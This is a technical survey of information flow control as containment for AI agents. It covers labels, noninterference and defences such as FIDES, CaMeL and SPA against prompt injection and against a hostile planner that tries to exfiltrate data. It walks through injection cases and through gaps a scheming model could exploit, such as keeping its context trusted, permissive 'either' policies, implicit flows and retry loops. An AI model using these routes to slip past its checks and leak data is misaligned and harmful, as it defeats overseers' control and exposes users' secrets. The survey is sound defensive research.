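# Information flow control as containment for an AI model that tries to exfiltrate data

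## Labels, flows and the confinement problem

Information flow control protects data by tracking it through a computer system. Each piece of data carries a label, a tag that records who may read it or who may have influenced it. When a program copies or combines data, the system copies the label too, and it blocks any action that would send the data somewhere its label doesn't allow. The theory dates from the 1970s. In the past few years researchers have applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools (email, web search, a command line), reads the results and chooses its next step. The part of an agent that makes this choice, usually the language model, is called the planner.

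Most of that recent work defends against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them after the model reads them. These defences are designed for a model that is trustworthy until it reads the injected text. A hostile model, one that deliberately tries to move protected information to someone not allowed to have it, is a different threat. Computer security researchers faced a similar problem early on with useful programs that nobody had reason to trust.

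### The program and the bill

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson described a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called the service. The service needs the customer's private data to do anything useful, and the customer wants to be sure that none of it gets back to the service's owner. A bad service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data. Bad work leaves wrong answers that the customer can show when claiming compensation, but Lampson noted that a leak will generally leave no sign. He named the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

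In Lampson's cruder examples, the service keeps the customer's data until its owner calls it, writes the data to a file in the owner's directory, or sends the owner a message. An operating system can close these routes by controlling storage and messages, though Lampson warned that finding every kind of storage is hard. The customer's bill is harder to control. The owner must receive a copy, and the service calculates the amount, so it can choose one that encodes some of the customer's data. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel, as distinct from covert channels, which pass information through something not meant to carry it at all, such as the load a program puts on the machine.

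To stop a service from leaking data through its bill, Lampson proposed that the customer calculate the charge from published prices and the service's owner accept or refuse it, much as with a purchase order. He generalised this into a rule he called masking, under which the caller determines everything that a confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. A further rule, transitivity, requires any program that the confined one calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. Some programs will stop working under these rules, but no program can leak data, whoever wrote it and for whatever purpose. Because the rules don't depend on the service's intentions, Lampson's note is a better starting point for containing a hostile model than most of the recent literature on agents.

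However, masking works much better for a bill than for a language model's output. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells the story with a customer who cannot recompute the bill and can only judge whether it looks roughly plausible. That customer can no longer mask the service, so the leak is limited only by the channel's capacity (the most information it can carry per message) times the number of messages. Anyone who asks a model for a report or a piece of software is in much the same position, because a user who could work out the exact text in advance would not need the model.

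### Why access control falls short

Operating systems protect files mainly through access control. Each file has a list of who may open it, and the system checks that list when someone tries to open the file. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, observed that such checks help prevent information from being released but do not control how it spreads afterward. If Alice lets Bob read her file, she cannot control where he sends the contents.

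To protect her data with access control alone, Alice would have to grant access only to programs that will not leak it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) pointed out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that these are exactly the programs that already obey an information flow policy, and that access control cannot identify them. Myers and Liskov also noted that any code the data might reach needs the same trust as the program that first read it, and in a large system with downloaded parts nobody can vouch for all of that code.

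AI agents run into this gap when they use the network. An administrator can give an agent a fixed list of websites it may contact. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a design for a command line that tracks labels, argues that no such list can be right, because fetching a page from a public site is normally fine unless the requested address contains confidential text. A list that includes the site is therefore insecure, and one that omits it is too strict. Whether a request should be allowed depends on what the agent has already read. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) described the necessary step as "decoupling the right to access information from the right to disseminate it", and added that a practical system needs both kinds of control.

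### Labels, the lattice and the join

Denning's model has five parts: the objects that hold information (such as files or individual variables), the processes that move it, a set of security classes, a rule for combining two classes, and a relation that specifies which flows are permitted. Later authors mostly call the classes labels. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can produce a flow that violates the relation.

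She then argued that, on mild assumptions, the classes have to form a lattice. Information may always stay in its own class, so A → A. If A → B and B → C, then A → C, because otherwise a program could do in two steps what the rules forbid in one. And if A → B and B → A both hold, the two classes do the same job and one of them is redundant. These conditions give a partial order, in which some classes have no flow between them in either direction: medical and criminal records could be such a pair. A lattice requires in addition that any two classes have a least upper bound, the lowest class into which both may flow. This is the join, written ⊔. Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels:

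label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), for any z computed from x and y.

The smallest useful lattice has a public label L (low) and a secret label H (high). The join of L and H is H, so a public text with one secret sentence mixed in becomes secret as a whole. A richer lattice uses sets of readers as labels. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Somebody writes a summary of both. A has no permission for the second document and D has none for the first, which leaves B and C:

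{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Moving up this lattice removes readers, so the join is the intersection of the reader sets. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same lattice in an AI agent. A check lets the agent send data only if every recipient is in the data's reader set. The summary can go to B, or to B and C together, but if the agent adds D, the check blocks the message.

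Myers and Liskov's scheme keeps a separate reader set for each owner of the data and allows only readers who appear in every set to read it. This requires some bookkeeping, but it lets each owner relax the terms on their own contribution without changing anyone else's. Such an authorised exception, which releases secret information or something derived from it, is called a declassification.

The same method works for integrity, where the label records whether an untrusted source may have influenced the data. Combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data. Defences against prompt injection rely heavily on integrity labels, because a web page written by a stranger is labelled untrusted on arrival, whatever its text contains.

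In an ordinary program, the system can track each variable separately. A language model takes in everything as one stream of text, and nobody can yet tell which parts of the input shaped which parts of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts that, for now, the output has to carry the combined labels of all the input. Agent designs therefore keep a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far in the session and can only become more restrictive. The resulting loss of usefulness is called label creep. Sabelfeld and Myers had already given it as a reason why run-time labelling had proved too restrictive for general use, and Gregory, Domico and colleagues find it again in simulated systems of agents in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). One advantage of this crude rule against a hostile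 model is that it assumes nothing about what the model did with the text it read.

### Explicit and implicit flows

A program can leak data without copying it. In the two programs below, h is a secret number and l is a variable that anyone may read. The operation "h mod 2" gives 1 if h is odd and 0 if it is even.

```
h := h mod 2
l := 0
l := h
```

```
h := h mod 2
l := 0
if h = 1 then l := 1
```

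In both programs, the final value of l reveals whether the secret number was odd. The upper program uses an explicit flow, in which it copies secret data into an output, and a system that carries labels along with the data will catch the copy on the last line. The lower program, an example from Sabelfeld and Myers, uses an implicit flow. It copies only the constants 0 and 1, which are not secret, but the secret affects which action the program takes, and that action reveals information about the secret.

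A partial remedy is to label the program's current position, so that everything the program writes inside a branch that depends on h counts as secret. This catches the leak when h is odd. When h is even, the program skips the assignment, so a run-time monitor has no write to check, but anyone who finds l still at 0 learns that h was even. The problem is manageable if l has a fixed public label, because the monitor suppresses the assignment when h is odd and l ends at 0 in both cases. Denning noted that a log of suppressed operations could then leak information itself. If labels move with the data, as they do in current agents, l ends up secret when h is odd and public when h is even, and the difference is visible.

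A monitor observes one run of a program, but whether information has leaked depends on how that run compares with others. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible executions. This makes it appealing to check a program before it runs. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes how a compiler can do this. It offers the method as an answer to Lampson's confinement problem, since the method can prove that a program's public results do not depend on its confidential inputs. However, the method needs program text to analyse, and a planner's choices come from billions of learnt parameters. Schroeder de Witt also argues that learnt agents generally have no complete specification to certify them against.

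An agent can leak data through an implicit flow, for example by sending a harmless email if the customer's bank balance exceeds a certain figure and sending nothing otherwise. The email contains no secret, but its arrival reveals something about the balance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines how two leading agent defences handle implicit flows. CaMeL, which has one model write a plan as code while a separate model handles untrusted text, blocks the simple version of this leak, but its tracking misses flows through branches the code does not take. FIDES, a design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), deliberately does not track secrets in control flow, so its confidentiality guarantee is closer to explicit secrecy, a weaker property that rules out explicit flows but permits implicit ones.

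### Noninterference

The property that excludes both kinds of flow is noninterference: changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, first stated it for users of a shared machine. One group of users, G, does not interfere with another group, G′, if nothing that G does has any effect on what G′ sees. Formally, for every sequence w of commands and every user u in G′,

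wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ

Here wᵤ stands for the output that u sees after the machine carries out the command sequence w, and P_G(w) is w with all of G's commands deleted. If u sees the same output with and without those commands, for every possible w, then G cannot signal to u through the machine.

Sabelfeld and Myers give a version for single programs. A program C is secure if, for any two starting states s₁ and s₂,

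s₁ =_L s₂ implies Cs₁ ≈_L Cs₂

The left side means that the two states agree on all public values, and the right side means that an attacker cannot tell the resulting behaviours apart. Both three-line programs fail because, with everything else equal, l ends as 0 when h starts as 4 and as 1 when h starts as 5. A program that copies l into h passes, since public data may flow into secret places.

Whether a program satisfies the formula depends on what the attacker can observe. The same program may satisfy it when the attacker sees only the final output but violate it when the attacker can also time the run. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs on identical data can differ. Garby and colleagues therefore require that changing the secrets leave the probability of each visible outcome unchanged, though, as is usual, they allow a secret to affect whether a run finishes.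 They give computer-checked proofs that every program in their small language for writing agents has this property, including agents that run code the model has just written. In the proof, the model can be any source of replies to the conversation so far, so the result does not depend on the model meaning well. It is one of the few recent results that apply directly to a hostile model, but it covers only what the language represents, which does not include timing.

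Strict noninterference is too restrictive for most useful systems. Even a login screen violates it, because rejecting a password reveals that the guess was wrong. Real systems therefore allow exceptions to it through declassification, and much of their security depends on who controls those exceptions.

### Four assumptions about the model

How much protection labels give depends on what one assumes about the model. The mildest assumption is that it makes mistakes. Besides plain errors, Kim and colleagues mention what they call goal pressure, where an agent trying to finish its task overwrites a protected file or sends data where it should not go. An error may still get through a gap in the checks, but because no attacker is searching for gaps, a defence that covers the common routes will prevent most of the damage.

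Prompt injection involves an outside attacker with a goal. In the threat model of Kim and colleagues, the attacker knows how the agent is set up, can tamper with some of the data that tools return, and can see some effects of the agent's actions, such as requests that arrive at a server the attacker runs. The attacker cannot directly read or alter the exchange between the agent and its model. Kolluri and colleagues treat the user, the planner's model and the tools as trusted. The corruption thus starts when the planted text enters the context, and the integrity label changes to untrusted at that moment.

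Kim and colleagues tested a severe form of this attack, in which the attacker dictates everything the model writes after the injection. No attack succeeded. This is close to a test of a hostile model, but not the same, because the attacker takes over only after untrusted text has come in. By then the label has already risen and the strict checks apply.

A hostile model acting alone gives no such warning. It may have read only trusted text, so its context label is still "trusted" even though its decision is corrupt. Kolluri and colleagues use a common policy that lets an agent send data out if all the recipients may read it or if the agent made the decision in a trusted context. The second condition is sensible with an honest planner because it lets users share their own data with new people, but a hostile planner can use it to bypass the recipient check whenever its context is trusted. Such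 a model has also seen the secrets and the tool descriptions, and it can wait for a good moment. In their agent, it would also know the policies and its own context label, because the planner is given both to help it avoid needless violations.

Acting alone still limits what a model can do. Nobody outside is looking for a faint signal, so the information has to arrive in a form that an unprepared reader can use, which usually requires an explicit flow. Whether a model would try is a separate question. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that act against their operators, borrows its categories from research on human fraud: a perceived threat, a perceived opportunity, and reasoning that justifies the act. Of these three, labels and checks affect only the opportunity.

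Lampson considered the worst case, a hostile program with a willing receiver. The service's owner wants the data and knows to look for it in the bill. Any observable difference in the agent's behaviour can then serve as a message, including which tools it calls, in what order, and how long it takes. Implicit flows therefore matter in practice, and noninterference becomes the right standard for the system. Denning likewise described users without clearance who collaborate "in arbitrarily ingenious ways" with users who have it. The two sides may not need to agree on a code beforehand, since capable agents, Schroeder de Witt argues, share enough knowledge of the world to settle independently on what a small signal refers to.

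### What there is to protect

An agent may handle user data, such as mail, files and bank balances, and an organisation's secrets, such as its designs, its source code and the passwords and cryptographic keys that open its other systems. Both reach the agent as text in the ordinary course of work, so they can carry labels from the start. In Kim and colleagues' running example, an agent compares a confidential design document with papers from the web, one of which contains planted instructions.

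The third asset is the model's own weights, the numbers it learnt in training. Whoever has a copy can run the model without its developer's controls. Weights differ from the other assets in size. A channel that carries one bit per second would leak a 256-bit cryptographic key in a little over four minutes, but would take about 250,000 years to leak a one-terabyte weight file. A capacity limit that protects the weights very well can therefore be useless for protecting a key.

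Labels are also poorly suited to protecting a model's weights. A model runs on its weights but does not normally read them as text, and they are stored in files on the machines that serve it. A label on those files can stop an agent's tools from copying them out. The join rule cannot sensibly extend that label to the model's output, because every word a model writes depends on its weights. Applied strictly, the rule would give all the output the same label as the weight file, and nobody outside the developer could read any of it.

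## How labels work in current AI agents

An AI agent runs in a loop. The software around the model sends it the conversation so far, and the model replies with a final answer or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Because the model can only request a call, the software can refuse it before the tool runs. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, checks labels at that point. Google DeepMind's CaMeL changes the loop by having the model write a whole program before the agent reads any outside data. Both date from 2025, and several later systems build on them.

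### Labels and checks in FIDES

In FIDES, each tool result carries a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. A tool can label a result as a whole or field by field, so an email's timestamp can be marked trusted while its body is marked untrusted. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally start out trusted and public.

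The simplest version of the design keeps one context label for the whole conversation and gives it to everything the model writes, including tool calls and their arguments. The tool's result gets the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of any stored data the tool may have read. The result then goes back into the conversation, where it may raise the context label.

Before running a tool, the software checks the call against a policy, and the paper gives two basic ones. The integrity policy lets only trusted context trigger consequential actions, such as sending money. It allows a call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ only if

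label(f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) is trusted.

The confidentiality policy applies to calls that send data out. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R is the set of people who would receive it, the call may go ahead only if

R ⊆ S.

One recipient outside the reader set is enough to block the message.

The confidentiality policy alone guarantees only that data goes to people allowed to have it, so an injected instruction can still trigger a call. The integrity policy alone lets the agent send secrets to anyone, as long as no untrusted text has entered the context. The Microsoft researchers treat such a release as intentional because an outsider's text cannot have caused it. This rule is called robust declassification.

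The tested agent requires both conditions for only one of its 27 tools, the one that adds participants to a calendar event. For sending email and four similar tools, either condition is enough. For the other 21, including those that share a file or post a web page, the agent requires only that the call came from a trusted context.

### A budget file and an injected email

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to read the department's budget file, look at her latest email and send Bob a summary of the budget. Alice and Bob are allowed to read the file. The email is from Eve, who works elsewhere, and includes an instruction to forward the budget to her. In FIDES's tests, an email's sender and recipients count as its readers, so Alice and Eve are this email's readers. The context label changes as follows.

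| Step | Integrity | Allowed readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice makes her request | trusted | everyone |
| The assistant reads the budget file | trusted | Alice, Bob |
| The assistant reads Eve's email | untrusted | Alice |

The last reader set is {Alice, Bob} ∩ {Alice, Eve} = {Alice}. If the model now follows the injected line and issues a call to email the budget to Eve, the call fails both tests because the context is untrusted and Eve is not an allowed reader. The software blocks the message without examining its wording, so it would also block a paraphrase or translation of the budget.

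The software also blocks the email to Bob that Alice asked for, because Bob has no permission to read Eve's email and anything the model writes now might draw on it. If the assistant had written to Bob before opening Eve's message, the software would have allowed the summary.

The reader check is useful even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't authorised to see them. A helpful agent could easily include them in its reply to Marco. But after reading both messages, the agent can write only text labelled for Alex, and the reader check stops it from sending that text to Marco on its own.

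### Hidden variables and a quarantined model

FIDES keeps the context label low by hiding restricted results from the planner. When a tool returns a result whose label is more restrictive than the context's, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call. Just before the call, the software replaces the name with the stored content and its original label.

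In Alice's case, the body of Eve's email stays in a variable, so the injected line never reaches the planner. The context remains trusted and readable by Alice and Bob, so the summary can go to Bob. The tested version would behave this way because it hides results only to protect the context's integrity. The full design would also hide the budget file, because the context starts out public.

When a task depends on what a variable contains, the planner can either open the variable, which raises the context label, or query a quarantined model, which is a separate model with no tools. The answer goes into a new variable that carries the labels of both the planner's context and the data the question was about. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this use of two models in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. Injected text can still cause the quarantined model to return a wrong answer, such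 as an empty summary, but that model cannot send data out.

The planner can also require an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software enforces the format by restricting which words the quarantined model can produce. FIDES then adds the type of the answer to its label and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

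A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. Free text has no fixed limit. Suppose the planner has to check whether an email asks for a meeting. The answer is untrusted, but its label records that it can only be yes or no, so a policy may let the planner create a calendar event based on it. The email's writer can influence the planner by at most one bit through this answer, which is too little to carry an injected instruction. A policy can also allow such limited answers about secret data, which declassifies a small amount of information.

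The join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no, so a planner that has read twenty such answers has the same type label as one that has read a single answer, even though the twenty answers may have revealed twenty bits. Garby and colleagues raise the related objection that someone auditing a run cannot tell whether an accepted value was the intended small release or a real leak. The Microsoft researchers did not test how well fixed formats work in practice, because few of the tasks needed them.

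### FIDES in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of the Agent Framework, the company's kit for building agents. The released version replaces reader sets with three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity. Each tool can declare the highest level it accepts and whether it accepts untrusted input.

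The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. A public report contains a hidden request to post the contents of a file that holds passwords. The agent can read the file, but reading it makes the agent's context private, and the framework then refuses to let it post a public comment. Developers can choose to send the blocked action to a person for approval instead.

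Labelling is optional for each data source, and the framework treats the results of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the least restrictive labels available. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads confidential files, neither policy will restrict what happens to the files' contents. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default.

Microsoft has also added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. In addition, it has added a way to attach labels to messages in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to outside tools. GitHub's server for that protocol can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. Like the research prototype, a sample policy for posting to a Teams channel makes an exception for trusted contexts and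 allows any message written in one. It also allows a message that every member of the channel may read. Any other message needs the user's approval.

### CaMeL writes the program first

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) to fix a weakness in the dual LLM pattern. Separating the two models protects the agent's choice of actions but not the data used in them. Willison illustrates this with a request to send Bob the document he asked for, using the address in the meeting notes. The planner has the quarantined model find the address. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the agent will then send the document to the attacker.

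Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. The planner sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and passes text to the quarantined model when the program says so. Every value carries a record of its sources and its permitted readers, and values computed from it inherit that record. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the tool, the arguments and their records, and returns allow or deny. For Alice's request, the program might look like this:

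```
budget  = read_file("budget")
email   = read_latest_email()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", budget)
send_email("bob@example.com", summary)
show_user(email)
```

The planner finished this program before the agent opened Eve's email, so the injected line cannot add a second send. The summary depends only on the budget file and the request, so Bob may read it. FIDES must hide Eve's email to get this result, while CaMeL gets it by tracking each variable separately. If the program had taken the recipient's address from Eve's email, the address's label would have recorded that source, and a policy could have blocked the send.

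This approach limits flexibility. The language has no user-defined or recursive functions, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), and the planner has to account for every outcome before it has seen any data. The same paper notes that tracking of a value stops once the value enters a model's conversation. FIDES's context label covers that case, though crudely.

CaMeL has two modes for tracking dependence. In normal mode, a value depends on the values used to compute it. Strict mode adds control dependence, so whatever happens inside an "if" also depends on the condition, and whatever happens inside a loop also depends on the data it iterates over. The interpreter can then refuse to send a message with harmless contents if the decision to send it depended on a secret.

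Strict mode still misses some implicit flows. Besides the problem of skipped branches, Garby and colleagues found a leak outside the interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary loop has the planner write another, and CaMeL does not track what passes through that loop. Whether a policy blocked a run may depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak a bit of information. One bit would matter little, but repeated attempts can add up. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce the leak, but there is no proof that this is enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose error handling and loose typing make flows hard to analyse, and recommends a purpose-built language.

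Because the plan is a program, software can also analyse it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's programs into a finite set of states and test rules about the whole run with a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path. One rule might be that the agent never cuts a computer off from the network without approval. If a program breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the path that breaks it and tries again.

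CaMeL's protection applies to one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three CaMeL agents, in which one read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. An instruction planted in the database remained harmless data until the coordinator included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as a trusted instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The paper proposes sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeping the labels attached to the data.

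### SPA and labels that outlast a query

Stored data causes a similar problem when one agent works over several days. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. If the label was not saved with the details, the account number looks like the agent's own trusted memory.

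SPA, published in August 2026, stores each result's value, label and short description separately. A later planner sees only the description, which an earlier planner wrote before any tool ran. The later planner can use the description to decide that Monday's invoice is relevant and include a step to retrieve it. When that step runs, the system retrieves the value with its original label, so the account number is still labelled untrusted on Tuesday.

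Like CaMeL, SPA has the planner write a complete plan in advance, but in a much smaller language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, or loop. A checker examines the plan before any tool runs. It gives both sides of every branch the label of the condition, and variables created inside a branch cannot be used outside it, which avoids CaMeL's problem with skipped branches. The checker accepts or rejects a plan using only the labels, so its decision does not depend on the secret values the plan will handle.

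SPA ends the query when the checker rejects a plan. It doesn't give the planner the reason or let it revise the plan, because Girrens and Wang want to prevent a planner from adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. Nikolaou and colleagues chose to explain rejections and allow revisions, which gets more tasks done but gives the planner information about the checks.

### Results on AgentDojo

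Most of these systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It injects instructions into the data that tools return, then measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports tests with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models that were well behind the frontier by 2026. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent, so hiding and quarantine did not improve this security result, but they let the agent complete more tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

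| Model and agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic, checks on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, checks on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

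The zero needs careful interpretation, because AgentDojo has no labels of its own and the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test the checks, but a company labelling its own data will not know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

In 2026, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with the newer GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 of 48 with them on, when it resisted every attack in the runs that finished. They also found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was normally enough to defeat it without the policies.

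Their own agent kept its checks on and completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't help much here because genuine and forged payment requests come from the same source, so the system must either refuse both or allow both.

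Girrens and Wang report that no attacks succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, and that 0.2% succeeded on a longer version they built with several queries per session. The checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer one. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside data in an action requiring trusted input, as many ordinary office tasks do.

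The most recent figures, from October 2026, suggest that AgentDojo's standard attacks now rarely succeed against the best models. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the rates for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% and 0.4%, and the version with separate channels reduced both to zero. These runs had no data policies, so they measure the benefit of fixing plans in advance. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score does not show immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every frontier model tested.

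All of these attacks arrive through data that a tool returns. None of the figures measures what happens when the planner itself tries to leak data.

### What the designs take for granted

FIDES treats the user's messages, the models, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted. SPA also trusts the user's request and the system's configuration, and it excludes "alignment failures that arise independently of information flow".

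Trust in the planner also shaped the guarantee that FIDES offers, explicit secrecy. To define it, take a run of the agent that starts from stored data d₁, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in that run. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every d₂ that agrees with d₁ on all public values,

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Testing for noninterference would mean running the agent again on d₂ and comparing what an outsider sees. Explicit secrecy instead applies the same steps, g, to both sets of data, even if the agent would have taken different steps on d₂. The comparison therefore misses any information revealed by the choice of steps, so an agent can satisfy explicit secrecy even if its decision to send a harmless email reveals something about a bank balance.

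The Microsoft researchers acknowledge this limit. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages, and their proof assumes that the language model always gives the same reply to the same input. In their view, noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which would make most agents useless. Explicit secrecy stops direct copying, which is how most practical prompt injections get data out. Choosing explicit secrecy over noninterference is much easier to justify when the planner is not itself trying to leak data.

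Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, also considers noninterference too strict and proposes a different replacement. An assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free violates noninterference, although it is doing its job. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. A computer-checked proof shows that one simple defence meets this standard. The defence permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content.

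The proof lets the attacker choose which text the model obeys and when, as long as each injection triggers a single call and the timing is fixed in advance. It does not cover a model that looks at a secret before deciding when to act. It also does not cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no plan to give the reference agent. If the plan itself leaks data, the reference agent leaks it too, so the comparison does not reveal the leak.

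The guarantee from Garby and colleagues holds for any model, honest or not, if the developer labels the data correctly and keeps the label checks in the tools. But their agent lets the planner mark untrusted data as trusted in the plan it writes, and nothing stops a careless or hostile planner from doing so freely. In their system, this weakens the integrity guarantee but not the confidentiality guarantee.

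## What the checks still stop when the planner is hostile

Suppose Alice again asks her assistant to read the department's budget file and send Bob a summary. This time the planner itself is hostile, and there is no email from Eve or injected instruction. The assistant reads the file, which leaves its context trusted and readable by Alice and Bob. The planner then asks to email the whole budget to Eve, who has no permission to read it.

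### The integrity check passes

The integrity policy tests whether untrusted data could have influenced the call. Everything in the context came from Alice, the developer or the department's own file, so the call counts as trusted and passes the check. The check is working as designed. An integrity label records which sources contributed to a piece of text, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* lists the model among the trusted parts of the agent. When a bad decision starts inside the model, there is therefore no untrusted source for a label to record.

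The confidentiality policy, by contrast, forbids the email because Eve is not in the reader set {Alice, Bob}. Whether the email is sent depends on how the developer has combined the two policies.

| Policy on the email to Eve | Honest planner, injected email in context | Hostile planner, no injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity only | blocked | allowed |
| Confidentiality only | blocked | blocked |
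| Either one is enough | blocked | allowed |
| Both required | blocked | blocked |

The tested FIDES agent applies the "either" policy to email, on the reasoning that a release in a trusted context is intentional. If the planner is hostile, though, the intention is the planner's rather than Alice's.

Besides sending email, a hostile planner in a trusted context could use the 21 tools for which the FIDES agent checks only integrity, and the other four under the "either" policy. Of the 27 tools, only the one that adds participants to a calendar event still has a check that would stop the planner. The researchers chose these policies to stop injected instructions, and the policies did stop them.

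Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages has the same weakness. The released version of FIDES is stricter if the developer sets a confidentiality limit for every tool. In Microsoft's bug-report example, the framework would block a public post of the password file's contents whether the idea came from a planted comment or from the model.

Under the "either" policy, the agent becomes safer after it reads a stranger's email. Had the planner opened a message from Eve, its context would have become untrusted, and the budget could have been sent only if it passed the reader check. But FIDES lets the planner decide whether to open a variable, so a hostile planner can keep its context trusted by leaving such messages closed. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, even receives worked examples of when opening a variable is unnecessary. These are meant to help an honest planner avoid interruptions,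 but they would be equally useful to a hostile planner trying to keep its context trusted.

Integrity labels still make it harder for outsiders to direct a hostile planner. If Eve emails it a request for a particular figure, the planner cannot read the request in full without making its context untrusted. To keep the exception available, it has to work from what it learnt in training or found in trusted files.

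### The reader check still blocks copying

The confidentiality policy checks whether everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it. This check doesn't depend on the reason for the call, so it works the same way for an honest mistake, an injection and a hostile planner. Disguising the data doesn't help the planner, because everything it writes after reading the budget carries the budget's label, even an encrypted version or a one-word greeting.

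This protection depends on correct labels and on a reader check at every tool that can send data out. The policy as FIDES states it also has a gap. The condition R ⊆ S compares the recipients, R, only with S, the people who may read the data being sent, and doesn't include the label of the decision to make the call. This makes no difference for text the planner writes itself, because that text carries the context label anyway. But stored variables keep their original labels, so a planner that has read the budget can still send anyone a public announcement held in a variable. The planner's choice to send it may depend on the budget, even though the message contains nothing from the budget.

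A stricter policy would also check S_f, the set of people who may read everything that influenced the call:

R ⊆ S ∩ S_f.

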